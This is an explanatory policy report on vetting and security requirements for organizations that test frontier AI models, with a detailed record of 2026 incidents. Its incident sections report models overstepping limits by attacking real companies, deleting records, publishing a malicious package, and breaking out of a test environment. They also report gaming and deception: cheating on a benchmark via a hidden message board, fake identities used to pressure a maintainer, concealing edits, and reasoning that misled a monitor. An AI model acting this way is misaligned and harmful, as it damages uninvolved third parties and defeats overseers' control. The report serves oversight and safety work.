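# Accreditation and security requirements for organizations that test frontier AI models

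## Who tests frontier models, and what an entry requirement could check

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that develop these models test them in-house, and several also bring in evaluators, which are outside organizations that test a model's capabilities, behavior or safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names private evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

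Evaluators often work with material the public never sees. A developer may give them a version of a model without its training to refuse harmful requests, or internal reports on how its safeguards fail. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) observes that developers currently decide who gets access and in what form. Under an entry requirement, an evaluator would have to prove to a body other than the developer that it qualifies for certain kinds of access before receiving them.

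Auditing differs from evaluation, though one organization can do both. Auditors check a developer's claims, practices or legal compliance, and may or may not test models themselves. METR, a nonprofit best known for measuring what models can do on their own, once said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything. By October 2026, METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Such reviews are close to auditing, so a rule written for auditors may well cover organizations that consider themselves testers.

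### What evaluators do, and why developers and governments want it

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute took its present name in February 2025, describes how this testing is done. The cheapest tests are automated. The model answers questions, on chemistry for example, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a longer task, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which it must find text hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model for dangerous help or try to break its safeguards. Uplift studies, the slowest method, compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

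The institute arranged these methods in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they find something worrying, staff move on to manual work. The deepest assessments take several weeks.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, sorts developers' reasons for inviting outside evaluators into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, for example by rerunning its tests when it reports that a model falls just short of a danger threshold. Robustness means testing the same safety claim by methods the evaluator chooses, including attacks on the safeguards. Supplementation means adding expertise the developer lacks. A biosecurity expert, for instance, may help design a test that the company doesn't know how to write. These jobs require different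 levels of access. Rerunning a test may require a nearly identical model and the exact prompts, while a specialist who helps write a threat scenario might never use the model.

Governments want advance warning of AI developments, and their own evaluators can use secret information about threats that private groups lack. Regulation is also increasing demand for outside evaluation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. UK AISI thought the science of evaluation was too young for evaluators to certify a system as safe. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators lack common technical standards, which makes their results hard to compare.

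### What "access" consists of

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides "access" into access to the model itself, information about the model, and time.

Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send queries and read the outputs. This can include the chain of thought, the working text that a model produces before its answer, and access to "helpful-only" versions, which were not trained to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access gives evaluators partial access to the model's internals. They might see log-probabilities (the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, on a log scale) or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data they choose. White-box access exposes the model's activations, the internal values it computes while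 processing a text, and its gradients, which show how its output would change if its internals changed.

From these pieces the paper builds three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; versions saved during training; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; a switch for the safety filters | Fine-tuning on any data; control over how the model picks words; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Activations, gradients and raw output scores; fine-tuning toward a custom goal; the filters themselves |
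| Information | Dangerous topics in the training data; system prompt; brief statements about internal tests; design and performance of safeguards | Tool and data settings; detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the datasets; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; collections of attack prompts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
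| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that hang on the result |

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three phrases in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This is their own interpretation, and the code allows others. In January 2026, practice fell short of even the lowest level in some respects. Outside evaluators had had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

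These levels rank access by how much an evaluator can learn, not by how dangerous it is, so their order can mislead anyone designing an entry requirement. AL1 already includes reduced-safeguard access, meaning use of a model with its protective filters and monitors removed or weakened. That is enough for the paper's own example of deliberate misuse, in which an evaluator asks a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. Log-probabilities belong to AL2, yet their main hazard is that a clever analyst can use them to work out the model's size and architecture, which would hurt the developer commercially but rarely hurt anyone else. Fine-tuning, also at AL2, is more serious because it can bring out harmful abilities and produce methods for getting around safeguards.

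Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be the most dangerous thing to lose, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. None of the three access levels requires giving testers a copy. Even white-box tools can work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, although access to activations and gradients would make it easier for a thief to reconstruct the weights.

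In 2026 evaluators began to get a kind of access that the levels do not describe well. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "embedded assessment" for work in which evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Such work examines the company as well as the model. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The flaws METR found included a single setting that, when changed, made the system misclassify agents' traffic, so that much less of it was likely to be monitored. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. They had extensive access to documents and could read transcripts, but they could not query the model involved, so the engagement is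 hard to place on the AL1 to AL3 scale.

Access described as "employee-like" also varies. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving such access to a METR team. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised something similar in September, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a first phase. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site with access to raw chains of thought, at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and selected internal evaluations. Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot but said it did not meet Altman's commitment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with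 six people inside OpenAI for four months. An entry rule based on the phrase "embedded evaluator" would not distinguish between these arrangements.

### Who attests what to whom

Proposals for vetting evaluators borrow terms from other fields and often use them loosely. Each term is clearer when we know who makes a statement, what it covers, and who relies on it.

| | Who attests | What | To whom |
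|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An authoritative accreditation body | An organization is competent to carry out specified tests, inspections or certifications | Customers and regulators who use the results |
| Certification | An outside certifying body | A product, person or management system meets a standard | Buyers, employers and business partners |
| Registration | Mostly the applicant; the registrar vouches for the entry on the list | The disclosures are true, and the applicant will keep to stated rules | The state, and anyone who consults the list |
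| License | A government agency, or a body acting for it | The holder may do something that the law otherwise forbids | The holder, its clients and law enforcers |
| Facility clearance | A government security authority | An organization may receive classified information (its staff need personnel clearances as well) | Government offices and contractors that hold the information |

Accreditation and certification are easy to confuse. Certification of a company's information-security system confirms that the company manages security according to a standard, but doesn't assess the quality of its biology tests. Accreditation does cover tests, but only those within its stated scope. A laboratory's accreditation for one method is no evidence that its next method is sound, which matters because the field keeps developing new methods.

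Statutes do not always use these terms in these senses. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys US laws and bills on officially designated or licensed AI auditors, which several of the measures call independent verification organizations (IVOs). A California law will have AI auditors register with the state by 2029, which is registration in the ordinary sense. An Ohio bill offers IVOs a "license" but does not bar those without one from doing anything, so the license would work more like a seal of approval.

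When UK AISI doubted that testing could serve as certification, it meant certifying a model as safe. Accreditation is a judgment about the evaluator, which can merit it even if every model it examines is dangerous. The two judgments also need to come from different bodies because, as Kalkar and colleagues write, an IVO cannot credibly certify its own evaluators, methods or designation.

### Competence, independence, secrecy and containment

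An entry requirement could check an evaluator for any of four properties. Competence means that the evaluator's tests measure what it says they measure and that its conclusions follow from the results. Independence means that nobody with a stake in the findings can distort them. Secrecy means that the evaluator can keep confidential information and access to the model from people who should not have them. Containment means keeping a model under test from acting on systems outside the test environment. An organization can have some of these properties without the others, as a few invented cases show.

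A defense contractor could hold a facility clearance, have personnel clearances for everyone on the project, and still test a model badly. Its team might ask the model for help making a pathogen, get refusals, and report that the model lacks the knowledge, without trying a helpful-only version that would have answered. Nothing would leak, but the report would understate the model's capabilities, which is the most dangerous kind of error.

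A university laboratory with excellent methods, whose results other groups reproduce, would not have made that mistake. But suppose one of its doctoral students leaves the access key for the helpful-only model in a shared code repository, and a stranger finds it and uses the model for two weeks before anyone notices.

A consultancy that has not lost a document in twenty years could still leave the worst result out of its report on a new model, particularly if the model's developer supplies two-thirds of its income. The firm's discretion would make the omission harder for anyone else to discover.

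Finally, suppose a nonprofit takes no industry money, knows its subject and keeps its access keys secure. It sets up a hacking exercise against an imaginary company, but one wrong network setting leaves the test machines connected to the internet, and the model attacks a real company with a similar name. Charnock and colleagues describe similar incidents from 2026, in which misconfigured test environments let models from Anthropic and Meta reach real companies' systems.

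Each of the four properties needs different evidence. For competence, Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests like those forensic laboratories use, in which several laboratories measure the same item and have their answers compared with a reference. For secrecy, they want the body that designates IVOs, or a contractor it trusts, to run physical and computer-security checks on each organization and its staff. Checking containment calls for inspecting the test environment, ideally while someone tries to break out of it.

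Independence is the hardest requirement to define, because money is only one of the things that can compromise it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of evaluation organizations, says that frontier companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The letter cites the group's standard, AEF-1, as one way to write down such terms. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He adds that the standard cannot address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. These are real gaps, but his larger charge, that industry has captured these evaluators, needs more evidence than funding and career ties. Such ties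 are a reason to check an evaluator, but they don't show that the evaluator changed a finding.

The hope of being invited back is visible in the Transluce pilot. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part, decides on requests for more access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. In response, Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which helps readers judge the report but leaves OpenAI in control of access.

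The properties can also conflict. When evaluators work in a developer's offices on its machines, the developer handles much of the secrecy and containment, so the evaluator has less to prove on both. But the evaluator then depends on the developer for nearly everything it sees. The wording of a safeguard can also change what it protects. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before an embedded evaluator may join one of the developer's competitors, which protects secrets. They cite as a precedent a US rule that bars certain senior bank examiners for a year from paid work at banks they supervised. That rule protects the examiner's judgment, whereas a bar on joining competitors would not stop an evaluator from seeking a job at the company under review.

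### The case for entry requirements

The argument for making evaluators prove themselves before they get access rests on four premises:

1. Access can cause serious harm.
2. Private contracts between developers and evaluators do not control that harm well enough.
3. An outside body can check the relevant properties.
4. The harm that the checks prevent outweighs what they cost, and the cost includes any testing that they prevent.

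All four have to hold. Someone who accepts that evaluators can do damage may still think that contracts deal with the risk, or that nobody knows how to examine an evaluator properly.

Access to frontier models can cause serious harm, but the size of the risk is disputed. The January paper by Charnock and colleagues lists theft, misuse and leaks among the dangers, but says that third parties are unlikely to leak information and that AL2 access is unlikely to pose significant security risks. If an evaluator leaks a training method, the developer loses money, so it already has a strong reason to prevent the leak. A public requirement is easier to justify when the harm falls on outsiders, as when a stolen key gives criminals access to a model without safeguards.

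The premise also fits secrecy and containment better than competence and independence. A tester that fails at secrecy or containment does harm through its access itself, while one that lacks competence or independence does most of its harm when somebody believes its report. A possible alternative for competence and independence is to leave access open and set conditions a report must meet before a regulator or developer may rely on it.

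The Frontier Model Forum's position on contracts is that evaluators must show they can handle privileged access responsibly before receiving it. So developers already run an entry check. It is likely to be strictest about protecting the developer's own secrets. It may be less strict about protecting third parties' computers, since their owners take no part in the negotiation, and it can hardly ensure that evaluators are independent of the developer, because the developer decides who passes.

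Whether an outside body could do better depends on what it is checking. Inspectors in many industries know how to examine locks, logs and staff vetting. The competence of AI testers is harder to examine because a proficiency test needs a reference answer. UK AISI called it an open scientific question how far any evaluation can bring out a model's full capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum says accreditation standards for the field are still at an early stage.

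The fourth premise is a comparison, and simple arithmetic shows what it turns on. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a serious incident without the checks and *q* the chance with them. Let *H* be the harm from one incident, *C* the cost of compliance, and *T* the value of the testing that no longer happens because evaluators drop out or start late. The checks are worth having when

(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C* + *T*.

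In a hypothetical case, an incident would cost $500 million and the checks would cut its yearly chance from 2 percent to 1 percent, saving an average of $5 million a year. If compliance costs $2 million a year, the requirement is worthwhile only if *T*, the value of the lost testing, is less than $3 million a year. UK AISI saw immense value in having many parties attempt rigorous evaluations, which suggests that *T* could be large. *T* is also the hardest quantity to estimate, because nobody sees the flaws that an excluded evaluator would have found.

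## What went wrong in 2026 when outsiders held access

The case for entry requirements rests on the premise that access can cause serious harm. In May 2026, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, published *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The paper lists seven risks that arise when a developer opens a closed model to outside evaluators. Google supported the work, which drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts.

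| Risk | What happens |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a hidden behavior |
| Safety bypass | Someone gets around the safeguards with crafted inputs |
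| Credential compromise | Someone gets hold of an evaluator's passwords or keys |
| Accidental exposure | A human or technical error leaves sensitive material open |
| Access persistence | An evaluator's access outlasts the work, and someone exploits it |

An eighth entry, weaponization, covers what may follow from the others, such as cyberattacks or large-scale disinformation. Hurel and colleagues caution that some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of their real examples did not involve evaluation. In the closest case, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on a public file-sharing network.

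The taxonomy covers human attackers and human error. Hurel and colleagues recognize misbehavior by the model as a separate source of risk but largely set it aside, and they leave out testing by government bodies. These limits were reasonable for a paper on information security, but most of the recorded damage from 2026 came from models that attacked outside computers during tests, and one of the main cases happened at a government institute.

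### Access that reached the wrong people

In April, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group, including an Anthropic contractor, gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. The group guessed the model's online location, helped by information that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. They reportedly used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

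Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". A week later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity center (Cal-CSIC), reported three intruders. According to the bulletin, Anthropic said it had revoked the access and had no other access-control concerns.

None of these accounts describes the vendor as an evaluator, so the case is evidence about outside access in general. It shows how someone with a legitimate role can reach a model their role doesn't cover. David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access. He also supposed that China already had the model, but offered no evidence.

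Two incidents at METR are more relevant here. METR (2026) disclosed at the end of August that in March an attacker had stolen a key that gave access to public models. A researcher had put an app for managing AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the app silently turned off its login. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model time. METR's staff often saw heavy usage and odd error messages, so these did not stand out. The developer had also granted the credits free of charge, so there was no bill that might have alerted anyone and no spending limit to stop the attacker.

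In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had mistakenly left open a route to unpublished evaluation data. The database was supposed to hold only material from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive model data. An independent security researcher reported the flaw. The attackers had probed the same route in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken anything non-public.

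METR calls both incidents near-misses, which seems right, since the stolen key gave access only to models that anyone could pay to use. The incidents still make credential compromise and accidental exposure more concrete risks for evaluators. METR's policy was to keep sensitive data behind information barriers, but in May some of that data was outside them.

### Models that reached real systems

The best-known failure of the year happened in OpenAI's own test, so vetting outside evaluators could not have prevented it. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said the environment gave the models no direct internet access. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were trying to cheat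 on a cybersecurity benchmark and had used an internal message board to help one another without the company's knowledge. One of the models was an internal research prototype, which OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model entered the real systems of an outside organization. These six runs made up three incidents and affected three organizations. All six ran in test environments that Irregular had built.

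Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had given the fictional target company a name that matched a real website's domain. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company instead, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three. Anthropic later reported that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

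In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software is installed from. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used the company's credentials to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model that could not reach its assigned target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the application was real.

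The prompts had told all three models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic's public filters and monitors were off, as is normal in such tests, although the models were not helpful-only versions. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every internet path beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. The two victims it had reached by July 30 had noticed nothing.

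In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found runs that its first search had missed, including a January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the abort command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. It then got into a third party's machine, gained administrator rights, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model had used up its token budget. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

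Other developers had used the same evaluator. OpenAI (2026) reported on August 4 that one of its models had exploited a real website during a test at Irregular, again because a fictional name matched a real domain. The model had operated the site with credentials it found. Two days later, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta confirmed the incident and attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular had told Meta about the incident, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*.

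Google's case involved Irregular too. Gemini models entered three companies' servers in May. Kerns (2026) wrote in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that they reportedly retrieved no information. Google confirmed the intrusions only in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. TechSpot criticized Google in *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) for keeping quiet for months.

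Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers had checked the fictional name but missed the little-known real domain. According to Irregular, the incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Attack activity is also normal in the logs of a hacking test. Customers typically expect results within 48 to 72 hours.

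That account covers only the cases in which a name matched a real domain. Anthropic said that each of its first three incidents came from a different scenario. The common factor was uncontrolled internet access, and Irregular itself says that most of the issues it found stemmed from it. An evaluator that works for several developers can also repeat one mistake across all their models, as happened here with four companies. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August that Irregular had cut off internet access for the models it tests until it had a new process for containing them.

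### When the internet was on by design

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents an open internet connection because it wanted its tests to reflect what a capable human attacker could do, and because the agents needed to download tools. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate isn't comparable to Anthropic's one in 23,500, which covers many kinds of test, most of them meant to be offline.

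In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. When people questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. One agent left messages and accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's model, for instance, reused an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed.

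The activity began on July 25, and for three days no one was watching the evaluation itself. On the morning of July 28, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, although it says some actions had limited effects and admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

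UK AISI acknowledged several mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The instructions never told agents how they could use the internet, or that they should not deceive people. UK AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities grew. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behavior, because some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. In October, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Anthropic had come to call its model's behavior severe.

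### Anthropic's changed diagnosis

In July Anthropic had described its three incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) In the company's view, the models had been misinformed, and it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic was somewhat optimistic because the most recent of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped on its own.

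By September 9 Anthropic had changed its mind. It now found that the models' reasoning was biased, because they tended to read evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It also found them reckless, willing to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

Much of the new evidence came from resampling. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the original transcript, edited the information it saw, and watched whether its actions changed. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking at about the same rate, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.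 It attacked far less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The internal research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

In another test, fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown the outputs it had seen during the incident, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic also rebuilt the scenario as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These last figures deserve less weight, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

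The revised diagnosis is more credible than the first because it rests on experiments instead of a quick reading of transcripts, and because it puts more of the blame on Anthropic's own product. But it doesn't clear the evaluator. Anthropic still believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended, and it has since set requirements for partners that run its pre-release models without cyber safeguards.

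This changes how much an evaluator's containment has to withstand. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe, so Irregular could hardly have learned of it from Anthropic. Some monitoring would also have failed. When Anthropic tried a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, it missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as fake. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behavior reliably. At UK AISI, the alarm came from network traffic, which does not depend on what a model writes about itself.

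No outside party has yet confirmed any of this. Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend. The agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. By early December METR had published no findings. UK AISI said in August that it also intended to have METR review its incident, but the scope was still under discussion.

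METR published two other pieces on Anthropic in the meantime, but neither fills the gap. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted from it most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which suggests that even a well-placed investigator may not be able to show the public the reasons for its conclusions.

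### Sorting the failures

The cases can be sorted by the property that failed, with the model's own behavior as a separate cause.

| Case | Who ran the environment | Main failure | Also involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key, March | METR | Secrecy | |
| Mythos Preview, April | A vendor to Anthropic | Secrecy | |
| Exposed data, May | METR | Secrecy (near-miss) | |
| Four Anthropic incidents, disclosed July and September | Irregular | Containment | Model behavior; competence in test design |
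| OpenAI, Meta and Google models, disclosed August and September | Irregular | Containment | Competence in test design, at least for OpenAI; model behavior unclear |
| 19 unsanctioned actions, July | UK AISI | Containment | Model behavior; competence in test design |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Containment | Model behavior |

Irregular and UK AISI might dispute some of these labels, since both stressed that no model had escaped a sandbox, the sealed-off area in which a test program runs. That is accurate, and it matters for judging how capable the models are. But containment can also fail through an open connection, which is no better for the owners of the outside systems than an escape.

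The two evaluators went wrong in different ways. Irregular had a connection that its customers thought was closed, which an inspector could have found by testing it. UK AISI knew about its connection and had accepted the risk, so an inspector would have had to challenge its judgment about what the newest models might do. The Hugging Face case is harder still because the models defeated a barrier. Irregular thinks better use of existing safeguards would prevent most incidents like these, but warns that this may change as models improve.

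The table lists competence only as a contributing cause. Giving a fictional company a real domain name is a flaw in test design, and so is setting a task that seems to have no permitted solution. The broken abort command in the January case was Anthropic's fault, and no requirement on evaluators would have covered it.

The record supports a limited form of the premise about severity. Access given for testing has already harmed people who had no part in it, through break-ins, stolen credentials, deleted records and exposed personal information. Every case with confirmed damage to outsiders involved a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked the behavior in its first three cases. None of the accounts mentions a stolen copy of a frontier model's weights or estimates the cost of the damage, and none describes harm close to the $500 million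 incident in the earlier hypothetical. A malicious package that ran on 15 systems within an hour could have spread much further if PyPI's security systems had not removed it.

### What the record cannot show

A leak may leave neither the transcripts nor the network logs that a model attack does. METR took weeks to notice a thief who was consuming hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of model time, and someone who copied a confidential report would be much harder to catch. The small number of known leaks from evaluators is therefore weak evidence that leaks are rare. A lack of independence is even harder to detect, because the result would be a reassuring report that nobody had reason to question.

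The known cases are also a poor sample. They come mainly from organizations that searched their records and published what they found, so an evaluator that keeps few logs would look safer than UK AISI. METR said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in its own evaluations, and promised a fuller update. Many smaller evaluators may never have looked. No one can count the victims with confidence either. Irregular says that models from different developers attacked the same domain, so two companies' disclosures may describe the same website.

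Even a large search can miss what its designers didn't think to look for, as Anthropic's first one missed the January intrusion. OpenAI learned a similar lesson in September from one of its web research tasks. Infosecurity Magazine reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. The posts were public, and independent researchers worked out what was happening.

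## Security conditions that evaluators accept today

An evaluator that wants to test an unreleased model signs a contract with the developer, which sets most of the security conditions the evaluator has to meet. The case for entry requirements assumes, in part, that these contracts don't control the harm well enough. The incidents of 2026 seem to support this, since most of the damage came from tests that developers had agreed to. But developers tightened their conditions afterwards, so the assumption also has to be true of the newer conditions.

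### What Anthropic asks of its testing partners

After its July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models. By August 31 it had resumed them under practices it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic has asked all outside testers of unreleased models with lowered cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. The practices apply in full wherever partners run cyber tests with their own software, sandboxes or agents.

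By default, a test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet connection. The sandbox's only outside connection is to the interface through which the partner queries the model, and the keys to that interface stay outside the sandbox, where the model cannot access them. Partners should verify this setup before every evaluation to guard against the error made at Irregular. The check takes little effort, because a script can try to reach an outside address from the test machine and detect any reply.

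Partners should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the test begins. The model analyzes the configuration and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The internet stays disconnected throughout, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. This rehearsal addresses the failure in OpenAI's own July test, where models got past a barrier through an unknown software flaw that a simple connection check would not have revealed.

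Anthropic advises partners to rehearse at length, because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs. Irregular put its incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. If a model escapes on one attempt in 10,000, a rehearsal of *n* attempts has a 1 − 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup> chance of catching an escape. That chance is about 10 percent for 1,000 attempts, and reaching 95 percent takes about 30,000. The number needed may be much lower, because a model told to escape will presumably succeed more often than one that gets out while doing another task, but a short rehearsal without an escape is still weak evidence that the environment is secure.

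Anthropic's list also includes confirming that the challenge can be solved. Agents that cannot reach a target often look for another route, and at least three of Anthropic's four incidents involved a model in that position. UK AISI's faulty prompt had created a similar situation. Checking beforehand would probably not have prevented the January intrusion, though, because the model had made its own target unreachable during the run. The abort command failed in that run, and Anthropic's practices do not require that a model be able to end a run itself.

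Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than facts ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open. The prompts in Anthropic's July cases falsely stated that the models had no internet access, which may have led the models to doubt that the systems they saw were real.

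Mythos 5's persistence in Anthropic's later experiments suggests that a model's obedience is less certain. The Australian government's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns organizations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends two measures missing from Anthropic's list: short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and rehearsals of the emergency shutdown.

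While a test runs, a monitor that knows the permitted scope should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and should alert a person and end the run if the model leaves that scope. UK AISI's agents acted on the live internet for three days before anyone noticed. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It admits that its security drive in the spring missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

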